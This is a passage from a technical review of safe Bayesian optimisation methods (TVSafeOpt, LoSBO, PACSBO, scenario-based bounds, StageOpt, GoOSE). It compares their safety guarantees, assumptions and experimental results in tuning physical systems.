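The second factor makes old readings less informative. In the example, the time scale $\sigma_2$ is 15 steps for the safety function. With a multiplier of 2, a noiseless reading of 0.91 at the seed would certify the seed as safe for the next six steps, after which the algorithm would need new data. With a time scale of 45 steps, the same reading would certify it until step 19, by which time the seed is already unsafe. So the time scale can be too long in the same way as an ordinary length scale.

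TVSafeOpt also uses a limit $L(t)$ on how much any value can change from one step to the next. At each step it widens the previous interval by this amount before intersecting it with the new one, and it certifies $x'$ from $x$ only if

$$l_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') - L(t) \ge 0.$$

In the one-dimensional example from the first section, the lower bound is 0.6 at the input 0.5, and $L = 2$. If values can also change by at most 0.1 per step, and no later test improves the bounds, the safe set shrinks as follows.

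| Steps since the last test | Lower bound at 0.5 | Certified inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | only 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | none |

In a system that doesn't change, the same bound would certify 0.2 to 0.8 indefinitely. If the safe set becomes empty, TVSafeOpt stops, and the operator needs another safe setting to fall back on.

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm is safe with high probability if the norm bound, the slope limit and the limits on change over time are all correct. Their proof that it finds a nearly optimal input covers only periods when the system stops changing. They concede that the limits on slope and change over time are hard to obtain, and offer a version without them that certifies inputs by the GP's lower bounds alone. The safety of that version again depends on the kernel, including its time scale.

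In the example with the moving region, TVSafeOpt's safe sets lay inside the true region at all three times shown, while SafeOpt's included unsafe inputs. TVSafeOpt's total shortfall from the best possible values was also 77.3% smaller than SafeOpt's.

The results were less favourable in a case study of three gas compressors, which had to meet changing demand with as little power as possible while they deteriorated. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they also covered 40.0% less of the region that was really safe, and the total shortfall was 74.9% larger. Li and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as ensuring safety, since some unsafe settings remained in the safe sets. The comparison still supports TVSafeOpt over SafeOpt for a drifting system if the operator can accept worse performance.

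Other ways of dealing with change also have limitations. An algorithm can restart from a backup setting when it detects a change, but Li and colleagues note that this trigger may fail. It can also treat the operating conditions as an additional input, but this requires a safe seed for each condition and works well only if the same conditions recur often. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* uses a kernel over inputs and time for several agents at once, so its norm bound must hold for every agent at every iteration.

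## Guaranteeing safety without a known norm bound

SafeOpt needs the norm bound $B$ to compute valid lower bounds, and engineers have no way to derive $B$ for a real system. SAFE-BOCP doesn't need $B$ because it allows a share of tests to be unsafe. For users who can't tolerate any unsafe tests, researchers have looked for other facts they can use to certify inputs as safe, or have tried to estimate the norm during the search.

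### LoSBO: certifying inputs by slope and noise

In 2024 Fiedler and colleagues proposed LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization. It keeps SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant $L$, but its safety no longer depends on the norm bound, the kernel or the confidence multiplier. Instead, the user supplies $E$, the largest error a measurement can have. If a test at $x$ has returned the reading $y$, LoSBO certifies every input $x'$ for which

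$$y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

Suppose the reading is 1.0, with $E = 0.1$, $L = 3$ and $h = 0$. The true value is then at least 0.9, and it can't fall to 0 over a distance shorter than 0.9/3 = 0.3, so LoSBO certifies every input within 0.3 of the tested one as safe. If it next tests an input at the edge of that region and reads 0.4, it also certifies every input within 0.1 of the new one.

The proof takes one line:

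$$f(x') \ \ge\ f(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ \ge\ y - E - L\,d(x,x') \ \ge\ h.$$

The first step uses the slope limit, the second uses the noise limit, and the third is the rule itself. Since the seed is safe and every later test is at a certified input, LoSBO never tests an unsafe input if $L$ and $E$ are correct. This argument involves no failure probability $\delta$.

LoSBO still uses a GP to find maximisers and expanders and to pick the next test among them. A bad model can waste tests but can't put an unsafe input into the safe set. The user can therefore set the multiplier to 2, change it halfway through, or refit the length scale after every test, any of which would put safety at risk in a SafeOpt run.

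The rule also lets the search move beyond the seed sooner. In the earlier example with a norm bound of 10, SafeOpt had to test the seed three times before it could certify any other point, even though the readings averaged 1 above the threshold. LoSBO needs only one reading at that level if the noise never exceeds 0.1.

### Choosing the noise margin

If the measurement error never exceeds $b$, setting $E = b$ is enough for safety. But it allows tests at inputs whose true value is barely above the threshold $h$, where about half of the readings may fall below $h$. A user who makes an emergency stop after such a reading would stop a safe run. Fiedler and colleagues therefore suggest $E = 2b$ for users who want to avoid false alarms. The rule then certifies only inputs with a true value of at least $h + b$, where no reading can fall below $h$.

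In the worked example, doubling $E$ to 0.2 shrinks the certified radius only from 0.3 to 0.27. A larger $E$ matters more when the seed's value is near the threshold. With $E = 2b$, the search can leave the seed only if the seed's true value is more than $b$ above the threshold, because a reading exceeds the true value by at most $b$.

Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so no value of $E$ is strictly valid. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the user sets $E = 0.3$, about one reading in 740 will be more than 0.3 too high, and about 4% of runs with 30 tests will contain at least one such reading. With $E = 0.4$, only about 0.1% of runs will contain a reading more than 0.4 too high. The guarantee then holds with high probability instead of certainty, which many users will accept.

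The proof also holds if the noise bound varies between inputs or over time, as long as the bound is known in each case.

### How LoSBO performed

Fiedler and colleagues ran LoSBO and Real-β-SafeOpt, the version of SafeOpt with a valid, computable multiplier, on random functions with a norm of 10. LoSBO used a multiplier of 2 to choose its tests.

| | LoSBO | Real-β-SafeOpt, correct norm |
|---|---|---|
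| Runs with an unsafe test | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started | 0.018% | 30.40% |
| Final performance | 90.90% | 82.45% |

LoSBO did better than Real-β-SafeOpt, although Real-β-SafeOpt had the correct kernel, norm, noise level and slope limit. LoSBO also finished slightly ahead of SafeOpt with a constant multiplier of 2, which reached 88.75% but made unsafe tests. Fiedler and colleagues attribute LoSBO's advantage to overoptimism. A multiplier of 2 is too small for functions with a norm of 10, but in LoSBO it affects only the choice of tests, where some overoptimism seems to help.

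The comparison favoured LoSBO in two ways. The slope limit was only 10% above the true one, and few users will know $L$ that precisely. If the user enters five times the true value, each reading certifies only a fifth of the distance that the true value would allow. In the main comparison, the experimenters also drew each seed from the stretch around the function's maximum where all values were at least $E$ above the threshold, so the search started with a safety margin and never had to cross a dip to reach the maximum.

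LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's second guarantee, that the search comes close to the best reachable input. The proof of that guarantee requires the GP's bounds to determine the safe set, which they don't in LoSBO. The search might stall if the GP's upper bounds near the edge are too low, because the algorithm would then stop listing the edge inputs as expanders even though testing them would enlarge the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such cases exist but found none in their experiments, and they point out that a user can always raise the multiplier if the search gets stuck.

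### Is the Lipschitz constant any easier to know?

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that the two numbers LoSBO requires are also usually unknown, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm.

They are right if $L$ has to be learned from the machine, because tests can only give a lower bound on it. For example, if two tests 0.1 apart give results that differ by 0.2, $L$ is at least 2, but it could be larger because the function may be steeper somewhere else. The steepest part often lies beyond the safety limit, where testing is not allowed.

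But the slope limit $L$ can be obtained from other sources, which so far is not possible for the norm bound $B$. In a short paper for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues suggest physical knowledge and high-fidelity simulations, and add that practitioners have to judge the assumption case by case. A simulation can provide $L$ only if it reproduces the region where the real system becomes unstable.

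The slope limit $L$ also has to hold in fewer places than the proof suggests. If the search range contains the straight line between any two of its inputs, $L$ only needs to be correct where the function is at or above the threshold. Along the line from a safe input to an unsafe one, a continuous function must reach the threshold before it drops below it, so the whole fall to the threshold happens where $L$ is correct.

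The difference can be very large. Tokmak and colleagues mention a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a parameter $a$ at every step, so it converges if $a$ is slightly below 1 and diverges if $a$ is slightly above 1. Suppose the system starts at a distance of 1, runs for 100 steps and must end at a distance of at most 2, with $a$ allowed to range from 0 to 1.1. The final distance changes at a rate of about 1.25 million per unit of $a$ at $a = 1.1$, but at a rate of no more than about 200 for safe values of $a$.

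Even with a slope limit of 200, the search is slow. At $a = 0.5$ the final distance is practically 0, so the safety value is 2, and one precise reading certifies only the values within 2/200 = 0.01. Getting from 0.5 to 1 would take at least 50 tests, although almost nothing changes between them. LoSBO's single slope limit has to suit the steepest safe part of the range, so its steps are smaller than necessary everywhere else.

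### Estimating the norm from data

Measurements can bound the norm from above only if one also assumes something about the function that produced them. *PACSBO* ("probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimization"; Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) is the first of two algorithms built on this idea.

PACSBO starts from the norm of the GP's mean, which is easy to compute. In the paper's experiments, this norm approached that of the true function from below as the measurements became denser, so using it directly would be too optimistic. PACSBO therefore trains a neural network to predict the true norm from the norm of the mean and a measure of how densely the measurements cover the domain. The training data came from SafeOpt runs on artificial functions with known norms.

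A second step checks the prediction. PACSBO generates random functions that agree with the measurements so far, up to noise. Each is a sum of 100 kernel bumps. The bumps at the tested inputs get whatever heights the measurements require, and the others get random positions and random heights between −1 and 1. The norms $\|\rho_1\|_k, \dots, \|\rho_q\|_k$ of these $q$ functions are known, and the predicted norm passes if it is at least

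$$\frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\|\rho_j\|_k + (N_{\max}-N_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2q}},$$

where $N_{\max}$ and $N_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest norms such a function can have. The second term allows for the error of an average over finitely many functions. If the possible norms span a range of 10 and $\delta = 0.1$, it is 1.2 for 100 functions and 0.17 for 5,000. If the prediction fails the check, PACSBO generates more functions and eventually multiplies the prediction by a safety factor.

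In one example the true norm was 1. The check required an estimate of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the estimate starts out cautious and tightens as data accumulate.

The theorem states that the estimate is at least as large as the true norm with probability $1-\delta$. It assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the unknown function. The measurements cannot confirm this assumption, and Tokmak and colleagues concede that one can construct functions for which it is false. They left proving the safety of the whole algorithm to future work.

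### A stronger guarantee, averaged over functions

The 2025 algorithm of Tokmak and colleagues comes with a proof of safety. It generates $m$ random functions in much the same way, sorts them by norm, discards the $r$ largest norms and uses the largest that remains as the estimate. The number discarded must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=0}^{r}\binom{m}{i}\gamma^i(1-\gamma)^{m-i} \le \kappa.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the permitted probability that the unknown function has a larger norm than the estimate, and $\kappa$ is the permitted probability that an unlucky sample of random functions makes that probability higher than $\gamma$. In the experiments $m$ was 1,000, $\gamma$ was 0.1 and $\kappa$ was 0.01, which allows the algorithm to discard about 78 norms. With $\gamma = 0.01$ it could discard only two. A neural network again contributes an estimate, which can only raise the result, and the guarantee doesn't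 depend on the network.

With this estimate in place of $B$, the probability that a run has no unsafe test is at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$, with confidence $1-\kappa$. For the settings in the experiments, this bound is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, compared with SafeOpt's guarantee of 99% at $\delta = 0.01$.

SafeOpt's percentage holds for each function that satisfies the assumptions, whereas the 89% is an average over functions, because the theorem assumes that the norms of the unknown function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. If one machine in ten has a norm above the estimate, SafeOpt's guarantee does not apply to that machine, and every run on it could be unsafe without contradicting the theorem. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the unknown function, and that their assumption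 amounts to a prior belief about the function.

This belief can be restrictive. With one input, each random function consists of 500 bumps with heights between −1 and 1, so its norm is typically about 13 before any tests. With a prior standard deviation of 1, a safety function that drops to −50 when the controller becomes unstable has a norm of at least 50. Practically none of the random functions would resemble it, and measurements taken where the controller is stable would not reveal the drop.

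To reduce this problem, the algorithm also estimates norms on small cubes around the tested inputs. Functions tend to be steepest where they are unsafe, so the norm on a cube inside the safe region can be much smaller than the norm over the whole range, and the search can move faster there. But a cube must extend beyond the safe set to help enlarge it.

The algorithm also replaces the Lipschitz constant with the estimated norm and a kernel distance. For example, with the Matérn kernel, a prior standard deviation of 1 and an estimated norm of 5, if the lower confidence bound at an input is 1 above the safety threshold, the algorithm certifies inputs within about 0.12 length scales of it as safe. If the estimated norm is too low, both this rule and the confidence bounds fail.

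Another weak point is that the algorithm keeps the smallest estimate so far. Each estimate may be too low with a probability of 10%, and the smaller of two estimates is too low whenever either of them is. A guarantee for each iteration therefore does not by itself extend to the whole run, although the paper states the result for all iterations together. The printed pseudocode also contradicts the proof by keeping the larger of the two estimates. Since the starting value is infinite, the estimate would stay infinite in an implementation that follows it.

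### What the experiments with estimated norms showed

Tokmak and colleagues tested the estimate itself on 200 random functions with norms between 1 and 10. It was too low for two of them, or 1%, compared with the permitted 10%. But these functions were also sums of randomly placed bumps, so the test shows only that the method works when its assumption roughly holds.

In the toy problems, estimating the norm was clearly better than guessing it badly. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt did not find the optimum within the available tests when it used a bound of 25, and it tested unsafe inputs when it used a bound of 1. The 2025 algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. On a function with a norm of 2, PACSBO stayed safe even when Tokmak and colleagues limited the heights of the random bumps to 0.04, which made its assumption far too optimistic, whereas SafeOpt with a bound of 0.4 did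 not stay safe. They note that PACSBO's guarantee means little in such a case, because the result then depends on the neural network.

A harder experiment used six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and several walking or swimming robots. Tokmak and colleagues trained a controller for each task by reinforcement learning. They then changed the simulation, for instance by adding wind, and let the safe algorithms learn a constant correction to the controller's output. The 2025 algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without an unsafe test. SafeOpt often crashed the lander when given a small norm bound, and explored little or stopped early when given a large one.

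Both algorithms also tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm with a free-swinging rod that the controller must balance upright. PACSBO used 15 tests and its successor 30, with no failures. Each algorithm has only one reported run, so the results show that the methods work on hardware but not how often they fail.

### Sampling the noise

SafeOpt's confidence multiplier also depends on assumptions about the noise. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from December 2025, instead assumes only that the user can simulate the noise. The method still needs a known norm bound, so it addresses a different problem than LoSBO and PACSBO do.

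Before each test is added to the model, the algorithm draws a number of simulated errors and takes the largest as the noise limit $\bar\epsilon_t$. Scenario theory, a branch of optimisation that works with random samples of a constraint, determines how many draws it needs. With a single function, a violation probability $\nu$ of 10% and a confidence of 99.9%, it needs 71 draws at the first iteration and 135 at the thirtieth. The multiplier is then

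$$\beta_t = \|f\|_k + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_t}{\eta}}\,\sqrt{\bar\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \bar\epsilon_t^2},$$

where $\eta$ is the noise variance entered into the GP and $\lambda_t$ is a number below 1 that depends on where the tests took place.

The paper claims that, with 99.9% confidence, the whole run is safe with probability $1-\nu$. The proof has a gap, because it requires all the errors so far to stay within their limits together, while the theorem about the noise bounds the probability of an excess only for each test separately. If each of 30 independent tests had a 10% chance of an excess, all 30 would stay within their limits in only 4% of runs. The danger is smaller in practice, since only the combined size of the errors matters and each limit is the largest of at least 71 draws. Users can get a sound guarantee by dividing the tolerated probability by the number of tests. For 1% over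 30 tests, this requires up to about 43,000 draws per iteration, which takes little compute when the noise follows a standard distribution.

Unlike LoSBO, the method has a theorem about reaching the best reachable input, but the search might never meet its stopping condition. The noise term in the multiplier grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests, and repeating a test shrinks the standard deviation at the same rate, so repetition can't bring the lower bound closer to the mean than about $\bar\epsilon$. The paper states that it does not establish a finite running time.

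In an experiment with weak, uniform noise, the algorithm performed about as well as one with the usual bounds. In a second experiment, the noise grew with the input and produced large errors more often than normally distributed noise would. The usual bounds led to unsafe tests, which the new bounds avoided. But the experimenters had given the usual method a noise level of 0.00001, when the true standard deviation was about 0.11 in the middle of the range. This understated the noise ten-thousandfold, so the experiment doesn't show how the usual method would perform with a realistic figure. The algorithm also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm over 200 tests, none of them unsafe.

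### Sampling whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (April 2026), from the same research group, extends the idea from noise to the unknown function. It requires no norm bound, Lipschitz constant or multiplier. Instead, the user describes the unknown function as a weighted sum of chosen building blocks, such as kernel bumps, and specifies a probability distribution for the weights.

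At each iteration, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a set of weights and a set of simulated measurement errors.
2. It changes the weights as little as possible so that the resulting function passes through the measurements after subtracting the simulated errors.
3. It repeats this many times, and at every input takes the lowest and highest values among the sampled functions as the lower and upper bounds.

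If 700 sampled functions have values between 0.2 and 1.4 at some input and the safety threshold is 0, the algorithm certifies that input as safe because the lower bound, 0.2, is above the threshold.

The number of functions the algorithm needs depends on the number of inputs in the grid. For a grid of 1,000 inputs, a violation probability of 10% and a confidence of 99.9%, the standard theorem requires 21,338 functions. In an example, only 41 of them touched the bounds anywhere. A newer theorem uses the number of functions that determined the bounds, counted after sampling. With this theorem, 674 functions were enough, though the algorithm had to draw 1,877 in total to establish this. The bounds were also tighter over most of the range.

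The guarantee applies to each iteration separately. With the experiments' settings, each test is safe with at least 90% probability, so the theorem would permit two unsafe tests on average in a run of 20, which is far from hard safety. Lowering the total risk over 20 tests to 1% would require a violation probability of 0.05% per test, which takes roughly 200 times as many sampled functions and widens the bounds.

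Like the norm estimate, this guarantee is an average over functions and assumes that the unknown function comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones. This assumption must also hold after the measurements, so choosing the right distribution for the weights is not enough. According to the paper, adjusting the weights as in step 2 generally gives a different distribution from the one that follows from probability theory. If the real function dips somewhere and none of the samples do, the algorithm will certify the dip as safe.

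The basis functions may contain jumps, which is an advantage because many machines switch abruptly between modes. Neither a Lipschitz constant nor a standard smooth kernel can describe a function with such jumps. With step-shaped basis functions, the bounds enclosed a discontinuous function after one measurement and after fifteen. The paper does not demonstrate a safe search in this case.

The algorithm did complete a search on a smooth synthetic function, finding the maximum in 30 tests, and on the Furuta pendulum. On the pendulum, it tuned two gains in 20 tests, all of which kept the arm within 90 degrees and the rod within 45 degrees of their central positions. By the end, the rod swayed much less than with the initial gains.

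### Comparing the methods

For hard safety, LoSBO is the strongest of these methods if physics or a trustworthy simulator can supply a slope limit and a noise limit. Its guarantee covers every function that satisfies the two limits, and a user can discuss both numbers with an engineer who knows the machine. Without such knowledge, estimating the norm is better than guessing it, but the safety claim then depends on the machine resembling the random functions. All the methods also need a threshold and a safe seed, which the table leaves out.

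| Method | What the user supplies | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-β-SafeOpt | kernel, norm bound, slope limit, noise level | A whole run is safe with probability $1-\delta$, for each function that meets the assumptions. | An underestimated norm allows unsafe tests, and an overestimated one stops the search. |
| LoSBO | slope limit, noise limit | Every test is safe, with certainty. | Too low a limit allows unsafe tests. A high slope limit slows the search, and no theorem promises a good final result. |
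| PACSBO | kernel, noise level, recipe for random functions | The estimated norm is high enough with probability $1-\delta$. The paper does not prove that the search is safe. | The true norm exceeds the average norm of the random functions. |
| Norm estimate of 2025 | kernel, noise level, recipe for random functions | A run is safe with probability $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$, averaged over functions. | The machine is rougher than the random functions, typically beyond the safety limit. |
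| Scenario-based noise bounds | kernel, norm, noise that can be simulated | A run is safe with probability $1-\nu$, subject to the gap in the proof. | The norm is wrong, or the real noise is stronger than the simulated noise. |
| Function-based bounds | building blocks, distribution of their weights, noise that can be simulated | Each single test is safe with probability $1-\nu$, averaged over functions. | The real function does something that none of the sampled functions do, and the risk adds up over the run. |

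## Choosing the next experiment and why exploration is slow

Testing a certified input is safe but may still be wasteful. SafeOpt tests the maximiser or expander with the widest confidence interval. This input is often at the edge of the safe set, where the model is least certain because the earlier tests are farthest away.

The one-dimensional example from the first section shows how this wastes tests. The threshold is 0, the slope limit $L$ is 2, and the safe set now runs from 0.2 to 1. Suppose further tests at 0.5 have narrowed the interval there to between 0.75 and 0.79, and the model's upper bounds at 0 and 0.1, the only uncertified inputs, are no higher than 0.7, so neither can be the optimum. The input 0.3 can't be the optimum either, but it is still an expander because it might certify 0.1. Its interval is 0.6 wide, and if no other candidate's interval is as wide, SafeOpt tests it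 next, even though the result can't change which input is best.

The waste grows with the number of inputs to tune. With one input, a safe interval has two settings on its boundary. With two inputs, a 20 by 20 square of safe settings has 76, and with three, a 20 by 20 by 20 cube has 2,168.

SafeOpt has to test some expanders, because a better region may lie beyond the edge of the safe set. But it chooses them without checking whether the inputs a test could certify as safe might contain the optimum.

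### The theoretical number of tests

SafeOpt's second guarantee is that it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safely reachable value after at most $t^*$ tests. Sui and colleagues define $t^*$ as the smallest whole number for which

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ \ge\ \frac{C_1\,(N+1)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma_n^{-2})}.$$

$N$ is the number of grid inputs in the reachable safe set, assuming the algorithm could learn the function exactly. $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error, $\beta$ the confidence multiplier, $\gamma_t$ the most information that $t$ tests could yield, and $\sigma_n$ the noise standard deviation. The prior variance is 1.

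The unknown $t^*$ also appears on the left in $\beta$ and $\gamma$, which makes the formula awkward to evaluate. A minimum is easy to calculate, though. $\gamma$ is never less than its value after one test, which is half of $\ln(1+\sigma_n^{-2})$. Inserting that value cancels the logarithm and gives

$$t^* \ \ge\ \frac{4\beta^2(N+1)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The table shows this minimum for a multiplier of 2.

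| Tolerated error $\varepsilon$ | 100 reachable inputs | 10,000 reachable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40,400 | 4 million |
| 0.1 | 161,600 | 16 million |
| 0.05 | 646,400 | 64 million |

Halving the tolerated error multiplies the minimum by four, or by somewhat more under the full formula, because $\gamma$ also grows with the number of tests. If $\beta^2\gamma$ grew in proportion to $\ln t$, for example, the factor would be about 4.5 at 160,000 tests. The multiplier of more than 300 from the 2015 theorem would make every figure over 20,000 times higher.

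These numbers are too high to be useful for planning a tuning run. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned their drone on a grid of 10,000 settings in 30 flights. The bound is much higher because the proof treats reachable inputs as if they always joined the safe set one at a time. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) sets out the argument in full for an algorithm that expands its safe set in the same way. While the safe set stays the same, testing the most uncertain expander keeps reducing the largest remaining uncertainty. After some number of tests $T$, that uncertainty is below $\varepsilon$, and at least one more input must then join the safe set if any reachable input is still missing. The proof therefore allows $T$ tests for every reachable input.

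In practice, one test can certify many inputs. In the one-dimensional example, a lower bound of 0.6 at a single input certified seven. Earlier measurements also remain useful as the safe set grows.

Exploration can still be slow on some functions. Losalka and Scarlett (2023), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, describe a function that approaches the threshold and then stays $2\varepsilon$ away from it, so each measurement there allows only a small step outwards. But they argue that even here the number of measurements needed should depend on the slope limit, not on the number of grid points. To show this, they sketch a simple procedure that tests the certified inputs repeatedly until their values are known to within $\varepsilon/2$, expands the safe set with the slope rule, and then repeats both steps.

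Suppose the flat stretch has length 1, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $L = 2$, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each stop then certifies at least the next 0.025, so the search needs at most 40 stops. About 200 tests per stop are enough to keep the total risk of an error below 1%, or roughly 8,000 tests in total. With 1,000 grid points on that stretch, SafeOpt's bound is over six million tests, even for a multiplier of 2. A grid twice as fine would double the bound, although the function and the difficulty of the search would stay the same.

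The bound is even looser for the variant that also certifies inputs using their own lower bounds, because the total number of grid points replaces $N+1$. The bound is useful as proof that the search finishes, but not as an estimate of how long a run will take.

### Restricting an ordinary optimiser to the safe set

The simplest way to avoid wasted tests at the edge of the safe set is to drop the expanders and apply an ordinary selection rule inside the set. SAFE-UCB does this with GP-UCB's upper-confidence rule. On the 2015 paper's random functions, it did worse than SafeOpt on average because it sometimes got stuck at a local optimum.

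The difference was smaller on real data. Sui and colleagues found that the average values sampled by SAFE-UCB and SafeOpt were very close for both the film ratings and the spinal stimulation of rats. SafeOpt reached only a slightly larger part of the film catalogue than SAFE-UCB.

A later experiment suggests when the shortcut works. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) restricted a different ordinary rule, max-value entropy search (MES), to the safe set. MES picks the test expected to reveal most about the function's best value. On 50 random functions, each used to measure both performance and safety, the restricted rule did about as well as SafeOpt. It did very poorly when performance and safety were two independent functions. Bottero and colleagues explain that with a single function, the edge of the safe set often also looks promising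 for performance, so the rule tests there and expands the set as a side effect. With separate functions, points at the edge are no more likely to look promising, so the rule doesn't favour them.

Most robots need separate limits for safety and performance, so the restricted rule is a poor choice for them. An ordinary rule also does badly when made as cautious as SafeOpt. In the 2018 paper, Sui and colleagues tested constrained expected improvement, which weighs the expected gain from an input against its risk of being unsafe. They limited the risk of each test to 0.1% to match SafeOpt's protection over a run of 100 tests, and the method failed to find the optimum.

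An upper-confidence rule can have a performance guarantee if the algorithm first learns enough about safety. In *Regret bounds for safe Gaussian process bandit optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2021) take many samples within the safe seed, use them to estimate a larger safe set, and then apply the upper-confidence rule in that set. The guarantee bounds regret, the total shortfall of all the tests from the best safe value. If regret grows more slowly than the number of tests, the average shortfall falls towards zero.

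The guarantee requires that tests inside the seed be enough to determine how the function behaves outside it. This is true of a straight line, because exact values at any two points determine the rest. Losalka and Scarlett point out that it can be false for a Matérn kernel. Their example is a function that is zero throughout the seed and has bumps outside it, some upwards and some downwards. The kernel permits bumps that are exactly zero beyond a certain distance, so no number of tests in the seed can show which ones are safe. The squared exponential kernel doesn't permit such bumps, so sampling only the seed may work there, but the details are complicated. An engineer who uses a Matérn kernel therefore can't rely on sampling the seed alone and has to keep extending the search outwards.

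### StageOpt: expand first, then optimise

StageOpt, the algorithm from the 2018 paper, separates the two jobs that SafeOpt alternates between. It works as follows:

1. It computes the safe set and the expanders in the same way as SafeOpt.
2. It tests the expander with the widest interval for any safety function, and ignores performance.
3. When no expander has an interval wider than $\varepsilon$, or after a fixed number of tests, it stops expanding.
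4. It spends the remaining tests on an ordinary optimiser, such as the upper-confidence rule, within the safe set.

Because of this separation, StageOpt never has to compare uncertainty about performance with uncertainty about safety, which may be in different units. In a clinical trial, doctors can use the first stage to test only whether a stimulus is comfortable, and measure its benefit later.

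StageOpt's theorem for the first stage, expansion, is essentially SafeOpt's, including the factor for the number of reachable inputs. The bound for the second stage has no such factor, so nearly all the dependence on the size of the grid comes from expansion, and StageOpt does not reduce it. Even if the optimum is next to the seed, StageOpt will explore the whole reachable set before it searches there.

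Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions of two inputs over a 25 by 25 grid. Each setting had 30 combinations of performance and safety functions, with ten seeds for each combination and 100 tests per run. StageOpt stopped expanding once the safe set had not grown for ten tests, or after 80 tests at most. It enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner, though the two were similar in the simplest setting. They made the safety functions vary only a tenth as much as the performance function. This probably favoured StageOpt, because SafeOpt neglects expanders when the uncertainty about performance is ten times as large as the uncertainty about safety, unless the user rescales the widths of the confidence intervals.

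StageOpt also chose stimulation patterns to improve the grip of a tetraplegic patient who had a 32-channel electrode on the spinal cord. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, it based its choices on comparisons between successive trials. None of the patterns was unsafe. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 the results were clearly better than those of the physicians' best pattern.

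This is impressive for a live medical test, but more than half of the trials went into expansion. The study had one patient and no comparison with another algorithm, so it is unclear whether a more selective search would have reached the same result sooner. The model also assumed that the patient's condition stayed the same for ten weeks. If it improved on its own, some of the late gain may be due to recovery rather than better stimulation.

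### GoOSE: learn about safety only on the way to a target

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), which lets an ordinary optimiser choose where to explore. The optimiser can propose inputs that are not yet certified as safe, and GoOSE then finds out whether they are.

It keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the inputs that the lower bounds certify, as in SafeOpt. The optimistic set contains every input that could still turn out to be reachable if the safety function were as high as its upper bounds allow, less the tolerated error $\varepsilon$. Each round has these steps:

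1. The optimiser proposes a target from the optimistic set.
2. If the target is certified, GoOSE tests it and gives the result to the optimiser.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified inputs by how useful they are for reaching the target, for instance by their distance from it. It takes the highest-ranked ones that a test at a certified input might certify.
4. It tests the most uncertain of the certified inputs that could do this, then updates both sets.
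5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the target is certified or has dropped out of the optimistic set. In the latter case, the optimiser proposes another target.

Suppose the safe set runs from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, the safety threshold is 0, the slope limit is 2, and the optimiser proposes 0.9. SafeOpt might test either end of the safe set. GoOSE tests 0.7, because a value of 0.4 there would certify 0.9, and the upper bound of 0.5 means such a value is possible. The test gives a lower bound of only 0.3, which certifies 0.8 but not 0.9. GoOSE then tests 0.8 and gets a lower bound of 0.25, which certifies 0.9. This takes two safety tests, neither of them at the left end. If the test at 0.8 had instead given an upper bound of 0.1, no input in the safe set could have been used to certify 0.9, and the optimiser would have had to propose another input.

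GoOSE has about the same worst-case bound on the number of tests as SafeOpt, including the factor for the number of reachable inputs. It needs that many tests only if the optimiser keeps proposing targets that require exploring everything. Otherwise it leaves part of the edge unexplored. The ranking in step 3 affects the speed of the search but not its safety.

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE, using the upper-confidence rule as its optimiser, against SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one input and 10 of two inputs. The average shortfall from the best safe value fell fastest with GoOSE, and its lead was larger with two inputs, where the edge of the safe region is longer.

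The experiment suited GoOSE in two respects. First, the same function measured performance and safety, so inputs at the edge of the safe set had values close to the threshold and were almost never near the optimum. Second, the average shortfall counts every test, so a method that tests many poor inputs early scores badly even if its final recommendation is equally good. That measure is right for a factory that sells what it makes during tuning, but it matters less to someone who only needs a good final setting. All the algorithms used a multiplier of 3 and certified inputs without a Lipschitz constant, so the theorem did not apply.

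Clearer evidence comes from a related problem with a fixed destination. On terrain models of 16 sites on Mars, a simulated rover that didn't know the slopes in advance had to find a route to a given point without climbing any slope steeper than 25 degrees. Over 64 such tasks, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements to find a first safe route as a method without a target. A competing method that also used the target needed 38% as many. It travelled much less while exploring, but isn't guaranteed to find a route if one exists. The slope model was unusually good because the experimenters had fitted it to 1,000 measurements from each map.

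### Choosing the test that reveals most about safety

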